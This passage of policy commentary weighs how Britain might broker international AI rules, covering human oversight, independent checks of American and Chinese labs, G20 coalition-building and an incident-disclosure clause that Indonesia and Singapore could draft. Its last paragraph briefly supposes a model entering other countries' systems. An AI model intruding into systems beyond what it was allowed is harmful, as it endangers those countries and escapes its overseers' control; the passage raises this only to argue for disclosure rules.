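Human oversight should be the easiest part to agree on, because both governments already say they want it and could sign a statement saying so without changing anything. Independent checks would be the hardest, because they would let outsiders into American and Chinese laboratories. Washington opposes global governance of AI, and Beijing may doubt Britain's neutrality because Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration two weeks before Burnham's speech.

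If the United States or China refuses, Britain could go ahead with the rest of the G20. Europe would provide some support. Eight EU member states backed a call at the UN in September for control of frontier models, García Herrero reports, though Trump and Xi ignored it at their summit. Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia and the Europeans together buy a lot of AI. If they made incident reporting a condition of selling to their public services, American and Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to comply even if their governments stayed out.

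The part on disclosing incidents is the most valuable for Southeast Asia. Indonesia could propose wording that requires a company or its government to warn any country whose systems a model has entered, whether or not that country belongs to the G20 or either bloc. Singapore, which other G20 hosts have often invited as a guest, could help write it.
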